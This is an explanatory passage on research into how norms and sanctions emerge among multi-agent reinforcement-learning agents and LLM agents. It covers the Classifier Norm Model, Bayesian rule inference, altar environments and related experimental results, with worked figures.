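Early on, the pattern is faint. With rates of 3% and 2%, a sample of 32 zaps would include about 19 at grey neighbours and 13 at red ones, and chance could easily reverse the order. The classifier needs many samples to detect the difference, and the public record supplies them. The record also gives all the agents the same evidence, so their classifiers tend to reach the same conclusion. If each agent learned only from its own few encounters, chance could lead some to punish grey agents and others red ones.

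This is similar to the public source that the buyers need in Hadfield and Weingast's model, except that the rules come from the agents' own zaps instead of being written in advance.

Compliance can strengthen the effect. When grey agents are hit more often, they are more likely to receive the second hit that takes away 10 points, which they can avoid by planting. More agents then plant, leaving fewer idlers for those who already prefer to punish them. If agents also zap those who plant the less common colours, the same process can lead the group to agree on one colour, which addresses the start-up problem as well as the free-rider problem.

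However, this process does not favour useful norms. The classifier learns to predict zaps, and the pseudoreward depends on its predictions, so neither measures how much food the group gets. If agents had zapped red neighbours slightly more often at the start, the same steps would have encouraged them to punish planting. A group that began by planting blue berries and zapping idlers could likewise settle on blue, which no agent prefers. Agents' game rewards can discourage a bad norm, but a single agent that departs from it may be zapped for doing so.

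Vinitsky and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how the group selects a pattern and keeps it stable. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that "bandwagon-like" dynamics will also arise in groups of language-model-like agents, without any pseudoreward, because each sanction is a precedent that makes others more likely to sanction the same behaviour. CNM agents also learn from sanctions against others, but they need a reward to turn that knowledge into punishment.

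### Norms the classifier cannot learn

The classifier uses a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible sign. It could not learn to condemn the theft if the child had wiped its face. In Commons Harvest, where overharvesting leaves no sign on the agent, the classifier could not reliably learn whom to punish.

Many norms depend on what happened earlier. Some of the norms in Li and colleagues' *NormGym* require an agent to visit a certain area before sitting down, to alternate between moving and waiting, or to move only on particular turns. A picture of an agent in a chair does not show where it went first. A queue is easier because the agents' positions are visible, but one image may not show who arrived first.

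The policy network has a memory of earlier steps, but the classifier does not. An agent might therefore retain some information about a neighbour's earlier behaviour but be unable to use it when predicting what the group would punish. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving the classifier short video clips from just before each sanction, which could extend the method to norms about sequences of actions.

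The visible sign in both of their games is the agents' colour. Colour helps less than the mark in the taboo game, because it does not show which behaviour is wrong. A group could decide to punish grey agents, red agents or neither.

The CNM learns only from negative sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the definitions could be reversed, so that rewarding another agent would count as approval and failing to reward it as disapproval. They chose punishment because most research on sanctions and norms concerns it. As a result, an agent that cleans the river for everyone gets the same response, an absence of punishment, as one that merely avoids offending anybody.

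## What groups of these agents do, and whether the pattern lasts

Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents using the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) with ordinary A3C agents, which have no classifier and no pseudoreward. They used 20 seeds in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up with Startup Problem. Groups of CNM agents earned more in both games. But the improvement lasted only if the researchers stopped training the classifiers partway through, which they tested in only one of the games. Some groups also settled on a norm that suited none of their members.

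### How well the classifiers predict zaps

The classifiers quickly reached a high balanced accuracy, which rose above 0.9 in a tuning run.

Because zaps are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it predicts one. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of zaps and 90% of non-zaps, and agents zap at 2% of opportunities. Out of 10,000 opportunities, 200 end in a zap, and the classifier predicts 180 of them. It also wrongly predicts a zap in 980 of the remaining 9,800. A zap therefore follows only 180 of its 1,160 predictions of disapproval, or about 16%. An agent can earn the pseudoreward in all 1,160 cases, including the 980 where nobody zapped.

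The predictions are also partly self-fulfilling. Agents that earn pseudorewards for following the classifier adjust their zapping to match it, and Vinitsky and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy then converged quickly. High accuracy therefore shows that the agents zap consistently, but the pattern may be very simple. The researchers suggest that agents may at first just zap others of a particular colour.

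### More food from about as many zaps

In Allelopathic Harvest, CNM groups raised the dominant colour's share of the berry sites from a third at the start of each episode to an average of more than 50% during the second half. They also had a higher collective return than the ordinary groups. Collective return includes the points that agents lose when others zap them, so the extra berries more than made up for the punishment.

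The average share is a poor guide to how much food a typical group had, because yield depends on the squares of the shares. If every run reached 62%, with the other two colours splitting the rest, berries would grow about 36% faster than on the evenly split map. If half the runs reached 90% and the other half stayed evenly split, the average would still be 62%, but berries would grow about 72% faster on average. The CNM runs varied widely. Vinitsky and colleagues plot a curve for each run but give no table of averages or spreads, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely.

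In Clean Up with Startup Problem, CNM groups concentrated on one kind of pollution more than the ordinary groups did. This made the apples grow faster and significantly increased the collective return.

CNM agents zapped about as often as ordinary agents in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up with Startup Problem, so their gain did not come from zapping less and losing fewer points. The researchers conclude that it must come from how the agents used their zaps.

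The counts combine first and second hits. Twenty zaps at twenty unmarked agents take no points from anyone, while twenty zaps in quick pairs take 100 from the group. A change in timing could therefore raise the collective return even if the agents zapped the same kinds of targets. But a change in timing would not explain why one colour spread across the map, so better planting is probably the main reason for the gain.

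### Which agents get hit

If a norm supports the dominant colour, agents that plant it should receive fewer zaps than others. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by calculating how likely an agent of each colour was to be hit, using Bayes' rule:

p(zapped | colour) = p(colour | zapped) × p(zapped) / p(colour)

They then compared the logarithms of these probabilities. Teaching signal 1 is the value for grey agents, which are probably free riders, minus the value for agents of the dominant colour. Teaching signal 2 replaces the grey agents with agents of the second most common colour. When a signal is large and positive, an agent can avoid many zaps by planting the dominant colour, so it learns to do so more easily.

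The following invented figures show how the calculation works.

| Agent's colour | Share of agents | Share of zaps received | Zaps relative to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant colour | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Second colour | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Grey | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |

Here grey agents are four times as likely to be hit as agents of the dominant colour, so signal 1 is log 4, or about 1.4. Agents of the second colour are 2.7 times as likely to be hit, so signal 2 is about 1.0.

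Vinitsky and colleagues report that CNM agents punished departures from the established pattern more than ordinary agents did. Signal 2, the punishment of agents of the second colour, is the better evidence of a norm, because these agents have done the same kind of work as those of the dominant colour and differ mainly in what they planted. Grey agents have recently eaten, so they tend to be near berries, and others may zap them just to get the food.

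Even a modest reduction in the risk of a second hit can make planting worthwhile. An agent that spends 10 steps planting on a map covered in its favourite colour gives up a little under half a point from eating. A second hit takes away 10 points, so the agent gains overall if planting lowers the chance of one by about five percentage points.

### Private sanctions and a different pseudoreward

The researchers then changed parts of the design one at a time, with ten seeds for each change. They did this only in Clean Up with Startup Problem, which runs faster because it has fewer agents.

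In one version, each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions the agent had observed directly. These groups earned less than groups with public sanctions but still more than ordinary agents, so in this game a public record was helpful but not essential.

The difference probably comes from the number of examples. Suppose 16 agents each have an opportunity to zap at every step and take 2% of them. Over 100 steps, the public record gains 32 zaps, enough for one full training sample. An agent that learned only from its own decisions would have 2, so its classifier would be noisier.

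When Vinitsky and colleagues set both the pseudoreward and the penalty to 0.9, the collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary agents. The penalty was no longer twice the reward and was also smaller than the value of an apple, so either could explain the slight drop. They did not report how small the pseudoreward can be before the benefit disappears.

### Why the classifier has to stop learning

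In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues froze each classifier after a fixed number of steps by setting its learning rate to zero. The policies kept learning, so agents could still change whom they zapped and whether they complied. When the researchers left the classifiers unfrozen, the collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell.

The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest two possibilities. In the first, agents zap at random while exploring. Free riding declines quickly, and if agents don't cut back on zapping just as quickly, a growing share of their zaps hits cooperators. The classifiers may then learn that the group disapproves of cooperation.

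The balanced training method in the paper's appendix could make this problem worse, although the researchers do not make the calculation below. Suppose agents zap grey idlers on 10% of opportunities and red workers on 1%, and these rates stay constant while the idlers disappear. The formula for an ideal classifier's output then gives the following values.

| Idlers' share of opportunities | Overall zap rate | Output for grey idlers | Output for red workers |
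|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| None | 1.0% | No examples | 0.50 |

The agents treat workers no worse in the last row than in the first, yet the output for workers has risen to the threshold for disapproval. This happens because the classifier compares each context with the average, and the rate for workers has become the average. Any small difference between workers could then start a new pattern. If agents zap workers near ripe apples on 1.2% of opportunities and other workers on 0.8%, the output for those near apples is about 0.55. Agents then earn pseudorewards for zapping them, and the bandwagon effect can widen the difference.

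The second possibility is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while it trains on new data. Once nobody free rides, the record contains no new examples of agents zapping free riders. Further training can then overwrite what the classifier learned about free riders, and free riding can return unpunished.

In the first explanation, the classifier mistakenly labels workers as disapproved, while in the second it mistakenly stops labelling idlers that way. Recording the classifier's predictions for each colour throughout training would show which mistake comes first. Forgetting might also produce cycles, since returning idlers would supply new examples if agents still zapped them. The published curve averages ten seeds, so it could hide cycles that occur at different times in different runs.

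Freezing prevents both mistakes, but someone has to decide when to do it. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a group without freezing and noted when balanced accuracy passed 0.9. For Clean Up with Startup Problem, they tried 50 million and 100 million steps and chose 50 million. For Allelopathic Harvest, they tried only 100 million. They say the method can train fully online, without a simulator, but a group that learns only once, in the real world, has no trial run for choosing when to freeze.

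For Allelopathic Harvest, the paper's main text gives 50 million steps as the point at which the classifiers were frozen, but the table of settings and the description of tuning both give 100 million. The larger number is more likely to be correct, since 50 million is the setting for the other game. Most of the change in planting took place during the first 100 million steps, so a freeze at 50 million would have fixed the classifiers while the pattern was still forming.

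### How stable the groups were afterwards

The researchers followed Allelopathic Harvest for about 500 million steps. They plotted each group's berries inside a triangle, with an even mix of colours at the centre and a monoculture at each corner. CNM groups moved further towards the corners than ordinary groups, and those that reached a corner mostly stayed there. Members of a group near the centre might have been free riding or replanting one another's berries in different colours.

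After the first 100 million steps, a few seeds shifted slightly and one fell back to full free riding. If that was one of the 20 seeds in the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of collapse runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Nobody has explained why this seed collapsed when the others did not.

The frozen classifiers also continued to predict zaps fairly well, which Vinitsky and colleagues take as a sign that the norm drifted little. However, agents were still earning pseudorewards for zapping in line with those classifiers. A stronger test, which none of the reported variations included, would remove the pseudoreward once the norm had formed and see whether agents kept punishing.

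In the poisonous-berry game, experimenters set the list of offences from the start, so forgetting what counted as one was not a problem. CNM agents create their own list, but the researchers have to freeze it later to keep it stable.

### Groups that settle on blue

Several CNM groups in Allelopathic Harvest moved towards blue, the colour that no agent prefers. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to the bandwagon effect, which can amplify an early, accidental tendency to plant blue.

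The group earns about two thirds as much reward from a blue monoculture as from a red or green one, and no more than it earns on a map that is half red and half green. One colour can therefore cover most of the map while the group's reward is still low.

Switching from blue to red would double the rewards of the eight agents that prefer red and leave the other eight no worse off. Since every episode begins with an even mix, the group could in principle plant red in the next one. But the agents learn gradually, so some would start planting red while others still planted blue. The table shows the maximum rewards for maps that end up with both colours, assuming that both halves of the group eat the same number of berries and the agents that prefer red get the red berries first.

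| Red share of sites (the rest blue) | Reward per step, the eight who prefer red | Reward per step, the eight who prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Agents that prefer red earn less than before until half the sites are red. Those that prefer green earn less throughout the change and only break even when it is complete. The group earns less until red covers about 79% of the sites. Other agents may also zap early planters of red for planting the wrong colour.

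Freezing the classifier also makes a norm harder to change. If a frozen classifier labels red planters as disapproved, agents keep earning pseudorewards for zapping them, no matter how much the group would gain from a change. Vinitsky and colleagues saw a little drift among the groups with mostly blue maps, perhaps because the agents prefer other berries. The reward from food can therefore still move a group away from a bad norm, but the effect was weak in these runs.

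The researchers add that in some games the CNM might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it is a risk for engineering. They also note that even a useful norm takes effort to maintain, which may not be worthwhile in every application.

### Why punishment can preserve a bad norm

The evolutionary theorists Boyd and Richerson had reached a similar conclusion three decades earlier. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) showed that punishment can stabilise a behaviour whether or not that behaviour benefits the group, because individuals weigh the burden of complying only against the punishment for not complying.

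Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, extend this result to a choice between two norms. In their model, each of n group members contributes to one of two public goods. A contribution to good 1 costs the contributor c₁ and gives every member b₁/n, and good 2 works the same way. Everyone currently contributes to good 1 and punishes anyone who does not. A newcomer that contributes to good 2, and punishes the others for not doing so, does better than them only if

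(c₁ − b₁/n) − (c₂ − b₂/n) > (n − 1) × (p + k)

The left side is what the newcomer itself gains by switching. On the right, p is the damage it takes from each other member's punishment, and k is what it loses by punishing that member.

Suppose a group has 16 members, either contribution uses 1 point, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 8. Each member would gain 6 points a round if everyone switched, but a lone newcomer who follows the better norm is only 0.375 points better off. If p is 1 and k is 0.2, the newcomer also loses 18 points in conflicts, so the better norm can't spread even though every member would prefer it.

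The argument requires most of the group to punish, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe why that is hard to explain. If punishing benefits the punisher more than it harms them, punishers may spread at first, but only to a modest share of the population. CNM agents avoid this difficulty because the designer gives them all the same motive to punish, which applies equally to good and bad norms.

People also use punishment to enforce norms that make their group poorer. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), groups of four played a public-goods game in which each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group, so contributing nothing was best for both the individual and the group. Average contributions were 0.7 units a round among players who could not punish and 3.4 among those who could. In a second version, where contributions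 neither helped nor harmed the group, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6.

In the harmful version of the game, players who could punish earned 10.8 units less on average than those who could not. That figure appears to leave out the cost of punishment, because the extra contributions alone account for it. Players who could punish contributed 2.7 more units a round and lost a fifth of each, which comes to exactly 10.8 units over 20 rounds.

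Most punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. Retaliation was unlikely because players did not learn who had punished them, and their labels changed every round. In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues asked other people how appropriate each contribution was, with a prize for guessing the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Among those who first saw the record of a game with punishment, people who saw more punishment rated contributing nothing as less appropriate (rank correlation −0.67, 30 people).

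These players probably brought the idea that everyone should contribute from ordinary life, where it is usually useful, whereas the blue norm arose from chance events during training. In both cases, punishment preserved the behaviour regardless of its results. In a theoretical model from *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because whether a norm evolves depends on how much the individual loses from it, not on how much the group gains.

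### How a group might change its norm

Noblit and Hadfield also ask when members would give in to a reformer. They consider a "Change Agent" that follows the new norm and punishes anyone who keeps to the old one. A member that gives in ends its conflict with the Change Agent, but comes into conflict with the n − 2 members who still follow the old norm. Giving in is worthwhile only if

private saving from switching + cost of conflict with the Change Agent > (n − 2) × cost of conflict with one ordinary member

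In the 16-member example, a conflict with the Change Agent would have to be about 14 times as damaging as a conflict with an ordinary member. This power would also have to come from the new behaviour itself, without help from allies. When these conditions hold, the change benefits the group, but Noblit and Hadfield call them highly restrictive. The conditions don't hold in Allelopathic Harvest, where every agent has the same beam whatever it plants.

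Leibo and colleagues write that human norms also change through gradual drift and through deliberate interventions such as court decisions. For a CNM group, the closest equivalent to an intervention would be for the designers to unfreeze the classifiers and train them on examples of a different norm. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would also require the designers to know which norm is better, and the CNM was meant to work without that knowledge.

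Another possibility is competition between groups, in which groups with better norms survive or attract imitators. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) built a simple model of this in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*. Their agents stand on a grid, and each repeatedly chooses a role by trial and error. After receiving points for their roles, agents reward or fine their eight neighbours according to a table of rules that the whole group shares. For example, a rule might require hunters to give cleaners 0.6 points. Sanctions only move points between agents, so a punisher keeps the fine and an agent with no points cannot give any to others.

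A search procedure improves the table:

1. The group starts with random rules.
2. The procedure changes, adds or deletes some of them.
3. The agents learn their roles again under the new rules.
4. The group keeps the new rules if its average payoff rises, after a deduction for each rule in the table.

One of the two games represents a small settlement. Foragers earn food on their own, while hunters earn more but must hunt in groups of at least five. Cleaners remove waste and soldiers stop attacks, but neither role earns anything directly. Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. With evolved sanctions, they filled the roles the settlement needed. They came closer than any other learning group to the payoff Yaman and colleagues got by assigning the roles directly, and did better than agents built to care about their neighbours' payoffs.

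The rules that emerged were often short. In a settlement with heavy waste but no attacks, each hunter in one group fined foragers 1.45 points and gave cleaners 0.60. A cleaner with eight hunting neighbours would receive 4.8 points. If it switched to hunting, waste could build up until it cancelled the 6 points a hunter earns, so cleaning was the better choice.

In the second game, agents shared a pasture that never recovered once they had grazed it bare. Selfish learners all became greedy herders and destroyed the pasture. Sanctions led some to graze less or to become workers, who help the grass grow. Workers appeared even in a version where they had no effect on the grass, because each worker meant one fewer herder.

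The search often failed in this game. When the procedure deducted points for complexity, only 4 of 30 runs in one of the five environments and 7 of 30 in another found rules that kept the pasture alive. Average payoffs in those two environments were higher without the deduction.

Yaman and colleagues avoid the blue-berry problem because they select rules by their effect on the group's payoff, which the CNM does not measure. Sanctioning alone would not avoid it, and they note that the right set of sanctions could push their agents into any behaviour. Their method also requires a group to relearn its roles many times, at least once for each set of rules. The model represents competition between groups but simulates only one group.

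Agents in the model also can't refuse to sanction, which removes second-order free riding by assumption. Yaman and colleagues justify this by supposing a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes one version in which agents punish those who fail to punish, but CNM agents have no such norm.

### Replications and later work

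As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the CNM experiments, or a direct successor that tests the same kind of agent in other games or keeps its norm stable without freezing the classifier. The evidence that CNM agents' norms last therefore comes from one set of runs by the team that designed the agents.

Recent papers cite the work. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) explains how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria, in which players follow a shared signal and none can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also cites the CNM, and *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* cites the model by Yaman and colleagues.

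## Rules that agents can state, and public sources of the rule

A CNM agent learns what its group disapproves of by training an image classifier. The rule is spread across the classifier's weights, so nobody can read it, and changing it means retraining the classifier. Researchers have tried two alternatives. In one, each agent has a list of candidate rules, written as conditions, and infers which ones the others follow. In the other, something in the environment displays or announces the current rule, and agents have to learn to consult it.

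### Rules written as conditions

Oldenburg and Tan define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history, meaning what happened and what it did, and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. They write these functions as two kinds of rule:

- **Prohibitions** name an action and an effect it must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
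- **Obligations** have a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. If the river passes 30% at step 100, a cleaner that has done nothing by step 120 has broken the rule.

In their game, an apple is worth 1 and each action reduces the reward by 0.01. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The researchers generated 68 candidate rules by combining a few conditions and thresholds. These include sensible rules, such as not picking apples with few others nearby, and silly ones, such as never moving while facing east.

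An agent loses reward for breaking a rule in proportion to how strongly it believes in the rule:

adjusted reward = game reward − Σ P(v) × C(v) × v

The sum runs over all candidate rules. P(v) is the agent's belief that the others follow rule v, C(v) is the penalty for breaking it, and the final v is 1 if the agent has just broken the rule and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 1, an agent that is 60% sure of the rule about foreign apples expects to lose 0.6 by taking one, so taking it still brings a net gain. The penalty is a pseudoreward that the designer builds in to make the agent comply, so no agent has to punish another.

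The 68 rules can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways, so agents cannot plan for every combination. They instead use one of two shortcuts. They either follow every rule they believe with at least 95% confidence, or draw a random set of rules according to their beliefs, follow it for 10 or 15 steps, and draw again.

The agents choose actions by planning with a model of the game. Normally an agent plans to collect apples without breaking any prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting and plans the quickest way to fulfil that obligation. If several obligations are due, it fulfils them in the order they arose.

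### Learning a rule from an uneaten apple

Each agent assumes that all the others follow the same rules and are certain of them. This is often false, because the others may be learning too. But the assumption means the agent doesn't have to estimate what each of the others believes about the rules, and can treat any agent's behaviour as evidence of the rules they all follow.

The agent updates its belief in each rule separately with Bayes' theorem. It compares how likely another agent's observed action would be if the rule held with how likely it would be otherwise. To get these probabilities, it plans from the other agent's position and assumes that the chance of each action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value it computes for that action.

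Suppose a farmer walking along the edge of its own land passes an apple on the neighbour's side. For simplicity, assume that it can only step across and eat the apple or walk on, that whatever happens afterwards is worth the same either way, and that the alternative to the rule is no rule at all. The paper's appendix sets the penalty for breaking a prohibition at 1.

| | Value of eating | Value of walking on | Chance of walking on |
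|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Rule against taking foreign apples | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

The observer starts with a 5% belief in every rule. After seeing the farmer walk on, its belief in this one is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.089

One uneaten apple therefore raises the belief from 5% to about 9%. Ten such observations raise it to 96%, so an agent with the 95% threshold starts complying. If the agent then sees one theft, its belief falls to just under 95% and it stops complying.

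Each observation is weak evidence because the penalty exactly cancels the apple's value, so the observer expects even a rule-follower to steal half the time. With a penalty of 5, five uneaten apples would be enough.

The same observation equally supports two other rules on the list: never step onto a square with an apple, and never leave your own land. The observer can rule out the first only if it later sees someone eat an apple at home, and the second only if it sees someone cross a neighbour's bare ground. When the observer updates each rule separately, support for one rule can't reduce support for the others, though ideally it would.

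### Newcomers, replacements and groups without rules

Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times. In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. The newcomer counted as having learned a rule once its belief in that rule reached 95%.

| Steps watched | Share of the five real rules learned | Share of learned rules that were real |
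|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had learned roughly four of the five real rules, along with about nine that nobody was following. Some of these false rules overlapped with real ones, and others described situations that never came up. For instance, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty.

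It also made the opposite mistake. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this rule was only 0.4. The update cannot represent an agent that tries to comply and fails.

Groups that followed the five rules earned more than groups that followed none, and far fewer of their apple fields dried up. The cleaning obligations appear to have helped most. Leaving apples in sparse areas made little difference, perhaps because the agents gave up about as much food as they saved.

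The second question was whether rules outlast the agents that know them. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps, and three of them knew the rules at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer replaced it in the same role, starting with only a 5% belief in each rule. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive with lifespans of 600 steps, and agents that had followed them stopped doing so.

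Agents had fewer chances to learn obligations than prohibitions. A newcomer can learn a prohibition from all five other agents, because everyone obeys it, but it can learn an obligation only from the one other agent that shares its role. Drawing rules at random made obligations even harder to learn. If a cleaner is 80% sure of its duty and must keep to it through three draws, each lasting 10 steps, its chance of doing so is 0.8³, or about 51%. Otherwise it abandons the job before finishing, and the others see it not cleaning.

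In the last experiment, three agents started with no established rules and drew new sets of rules every 15 steps. Within 300 steps, they became almost certain of some of the same rules. Each of the 68 rules has a 5% chance of being in an agent's first draw, so that draw contains three or four rules on average. The other agents see it obeying these rules and may begin to obey them too. This resembles the bandwagon effect in CNM groups, but it works through imitation instead of zapping.

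It favours useful rules no more than the CNM does. Two of the most common results were bans on moving when the river was very dirty, which would keep agents from reaching the river to clean it. A ban on moving while facing east was also among the top four. The appendix gives the frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, but these are almost certainly fractions of the 13 runs (0.61 and 0.46), which would mean 8 and 6 runs. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the built-in penalty, which makes agents obey any rule they believe in, regardless of its effects. They expect better rules from agents that think strategically about which ones to follow.

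The experiment shows agreement forming among agents that all began with the same weak beliefs. It doesn't test whether agents already certain of conflicting rules would converge.

### What the speed depends on

Oldenburg and Tan write that their method needs "orders of magnitude" less experience than learning norms from sanctions by trial and error. The newcomer watched for 300 steps, while Vinitsky and colleagues trained the CNM's classifiers for 50 or 100 million steps before freezing them, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Oldenburg and Tan compared their result with step counts from other papers and did not run the methods side by side.

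The agents also had very different things to learn. Those in the CNM experiments had to learn to move, eat, plant and aim, and each group had to create a norm. The Bayesian newcomer could already plan, and had to answer 68 yes-or-no questions about rules that others were already following.

The newcomer also had two advantages that most learning agents in these games lack. It saw everything the others did, not just what happened near it, and its list of possible rules was certain to include the right ones. If the real rule were missing, the newcomer would probably settle on whichever listed rules best fitted the behaviour and follow them confidently. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could propose candidate rules, reducing the need for a fixed list.

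The method depends most on the planning model. An agent infers a rule when others seem to act against their own interest, so it needs an accurate model of that interest. If the model wrongly treats an apple as easy to reach, every agent that leaves the apple alone will seem to be following a rule. Planning also takes more computation at each decision than running a trained network, because each agent searches up to 20 steps ahead.

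Finally, the experiments left out sanctions. Designers can build a penalty for breaking rules into their own agents but not into a competitor's. An agent without the penalty would learn the rules just as well but ignore them whenever breaking them increased its reward. Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding punishment as another obligation, and the last of their 68 candidate rules is to sanction violators. Each sanction would then give agents evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it.

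### An altar that displays the rule

Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Altared Environments*, kept sanctions and displayed the rule publicly. They added an "altar" to the middle of the Allelopathic Harvest map. This three-by-three patch of squares shows the colour of berry that everyone should plant. Each of the 16 agents has an extra memory slot that stays empty until the agent steps onto the altar, when it fills with an image of the altar's display.

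As in the original game, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The approved colour was always red. Any zap takes 10 points from its target, and the researchers compared three versions of the game:

| Version | Zapper's reward, target not red | Zapper's reward, target red | Can agents look up the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | +10 | −10 | No |
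| Altar | +10 | −10 | Yes |

In the last two versions, an agent loses 10 points when its zap hits someone, but gains 20 if the target isn't red. If p is the chance that a target isn't red, the average gain per hit is 20p − 10, which is positive when p is above one half. This is easy to achieve early in training. If agents plant the three colours equally often, two thirds of random targets aren't red, and even an agent that zaps at random gains about 3 points per hit. In the poisonous-berry game of Köster and colleagues, by contrast, beginners usually lost points by zapping.

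With free sanctioning, no colour took over. In both of the other versions, the trained agents had covered more than 95% of the map with red halfway through an episode, so the bounty was enough to produce a monoculture without the altar. But groups with the altar approached a monoculture sooner and earned more throughout training. After 400 rounds of training, or nearly 13 million steps, most agents in the altar groups had stopped free riding and planting other colours, while several in the hidden-rule groups had not.

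The two versions differed most clearly in punishment. Correct zaps became more frequent with the altar but died out under the hidden rule, even though some free riders were left to punish. Wrong zaps became rarer in both versions.

It isn't obvious why the altar made this difference. The altar always displayed red, so an agent's memory slot indicated only whether the agent had visited it. The hidden-rule agents had the same bounty and could have learned from it alone to zap anyone who wasn't red. Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the display helps agents connect the rule with the reward for enforcing it. It is equally possible that the altar drew agents to the centre of the map, where they met more offenders. Testing an altar that displayed a meaningless picture would help to separate the two explanations.

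The evidence is also limited. *Altared Environments* is a short workshop paper that does not report how many seeds it used. Its reward curves include berries and the points that agents lose when others zap them, but leave out the points that agents lose and gain by zapping others. This omission matters because one correct zap earns as much as ten ordinary berries. The curves therefore measure how well the group feeds itself rather than the full reward that its members are trying to maximise.

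### A rule that changes

The conference tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that gives agents a real reason to consult the altar. It is a game of Commons Harvest with seven agents and six patches of apples, grouped into a red, a blue and a green zone. Agents may harvest in only one zone at a time. When its apples run low, the game switches to another, favouring zones with more apples, and the altar changes colour to match. If all three zones are badly depleted, the altar displays a yellow fire, meaning nobody may harvest.

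An agent that zaps another loses 10 points, and the target is removed for 25 steps. The zapper receives 20 points if the target was harvesting in the wrong place. The comparison version has no altar, but the rule and the rewards change in the same way.

Groups with the altar had a significantly higher collective return, depleted fewer apples, and made more correct zaps and fewer wrong ones. The agents learned to visit the altar regularly, which suggests its changing display was useful to them. Without the altar, an agent can discover a rule change only by zapping someone and seeing whether it gains or loses points.

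This design also suits Commons Harvest, where overharvesting leaves no visible sign on an agent. Under the altar's rule, others only need to see where an agent is eating.

Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with norms. The game favours zones with plenty of apples, so the altar also shows agents where to find food, and a selfish agent would visit it even if nobody punished anyone. The researchers could test this by keeping the altar and removing the bounty. The tutorial reports only the direction of these results, and no full paper on this version appears to have followed.

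### Working out which authority counts

The altar games have one altar, and the game's bounty always matches it. Real groups may have several would-be authorities, some of which everyone ignores. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with language-model agents in a village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more "Chieftains" announce which of up to five fruits to pick. A newcomer, told only to be a good citizen, has to work out whose announcements matter.

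The other villagers follow fixed programs. They pick a fruit and criticise anyone who picks a different one. Criticism is the only sanction, and nobody gains or loses anything by it. According to the newcomer's prompt, the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit, but the game doesn't model this benefit.

The newcomer with a "normative module" predicts whether the community would criticise each action it is considering, and whether each Chieftain would. It then compares these predictions with what it has seen and keeps a weight for each Chieftain, using the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which reduces a source's weight whenever the source makes a wrong prediction. If each mistake halves the weight, for example, a Chieftain whose orders conflict with the villagers' criticism four times in a row keeps a sixteenth of its original weight.

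In the first experiment, the only Chieftain called for apples and all the villagers picked something else. A newcomer with the module often obeyed the Chieftain when there was one other villager, but almost entirely stopped picking apples when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking them despite the criticism. In the second experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several Chieftains. The newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially in small villages.

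The newcomers settled into their habits within 4 to 8 rounds, far faster than the agents at the altar, but they ran on GPT-4, which had already been trained on text about chiefs, orders and criticism. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times and measured what the newcomer picked, not whom it criticised. The experiment tests whether an agent can recognise an authority and comply with it, but not whether it would enforce the authority's rule if criticising others left it worse off.

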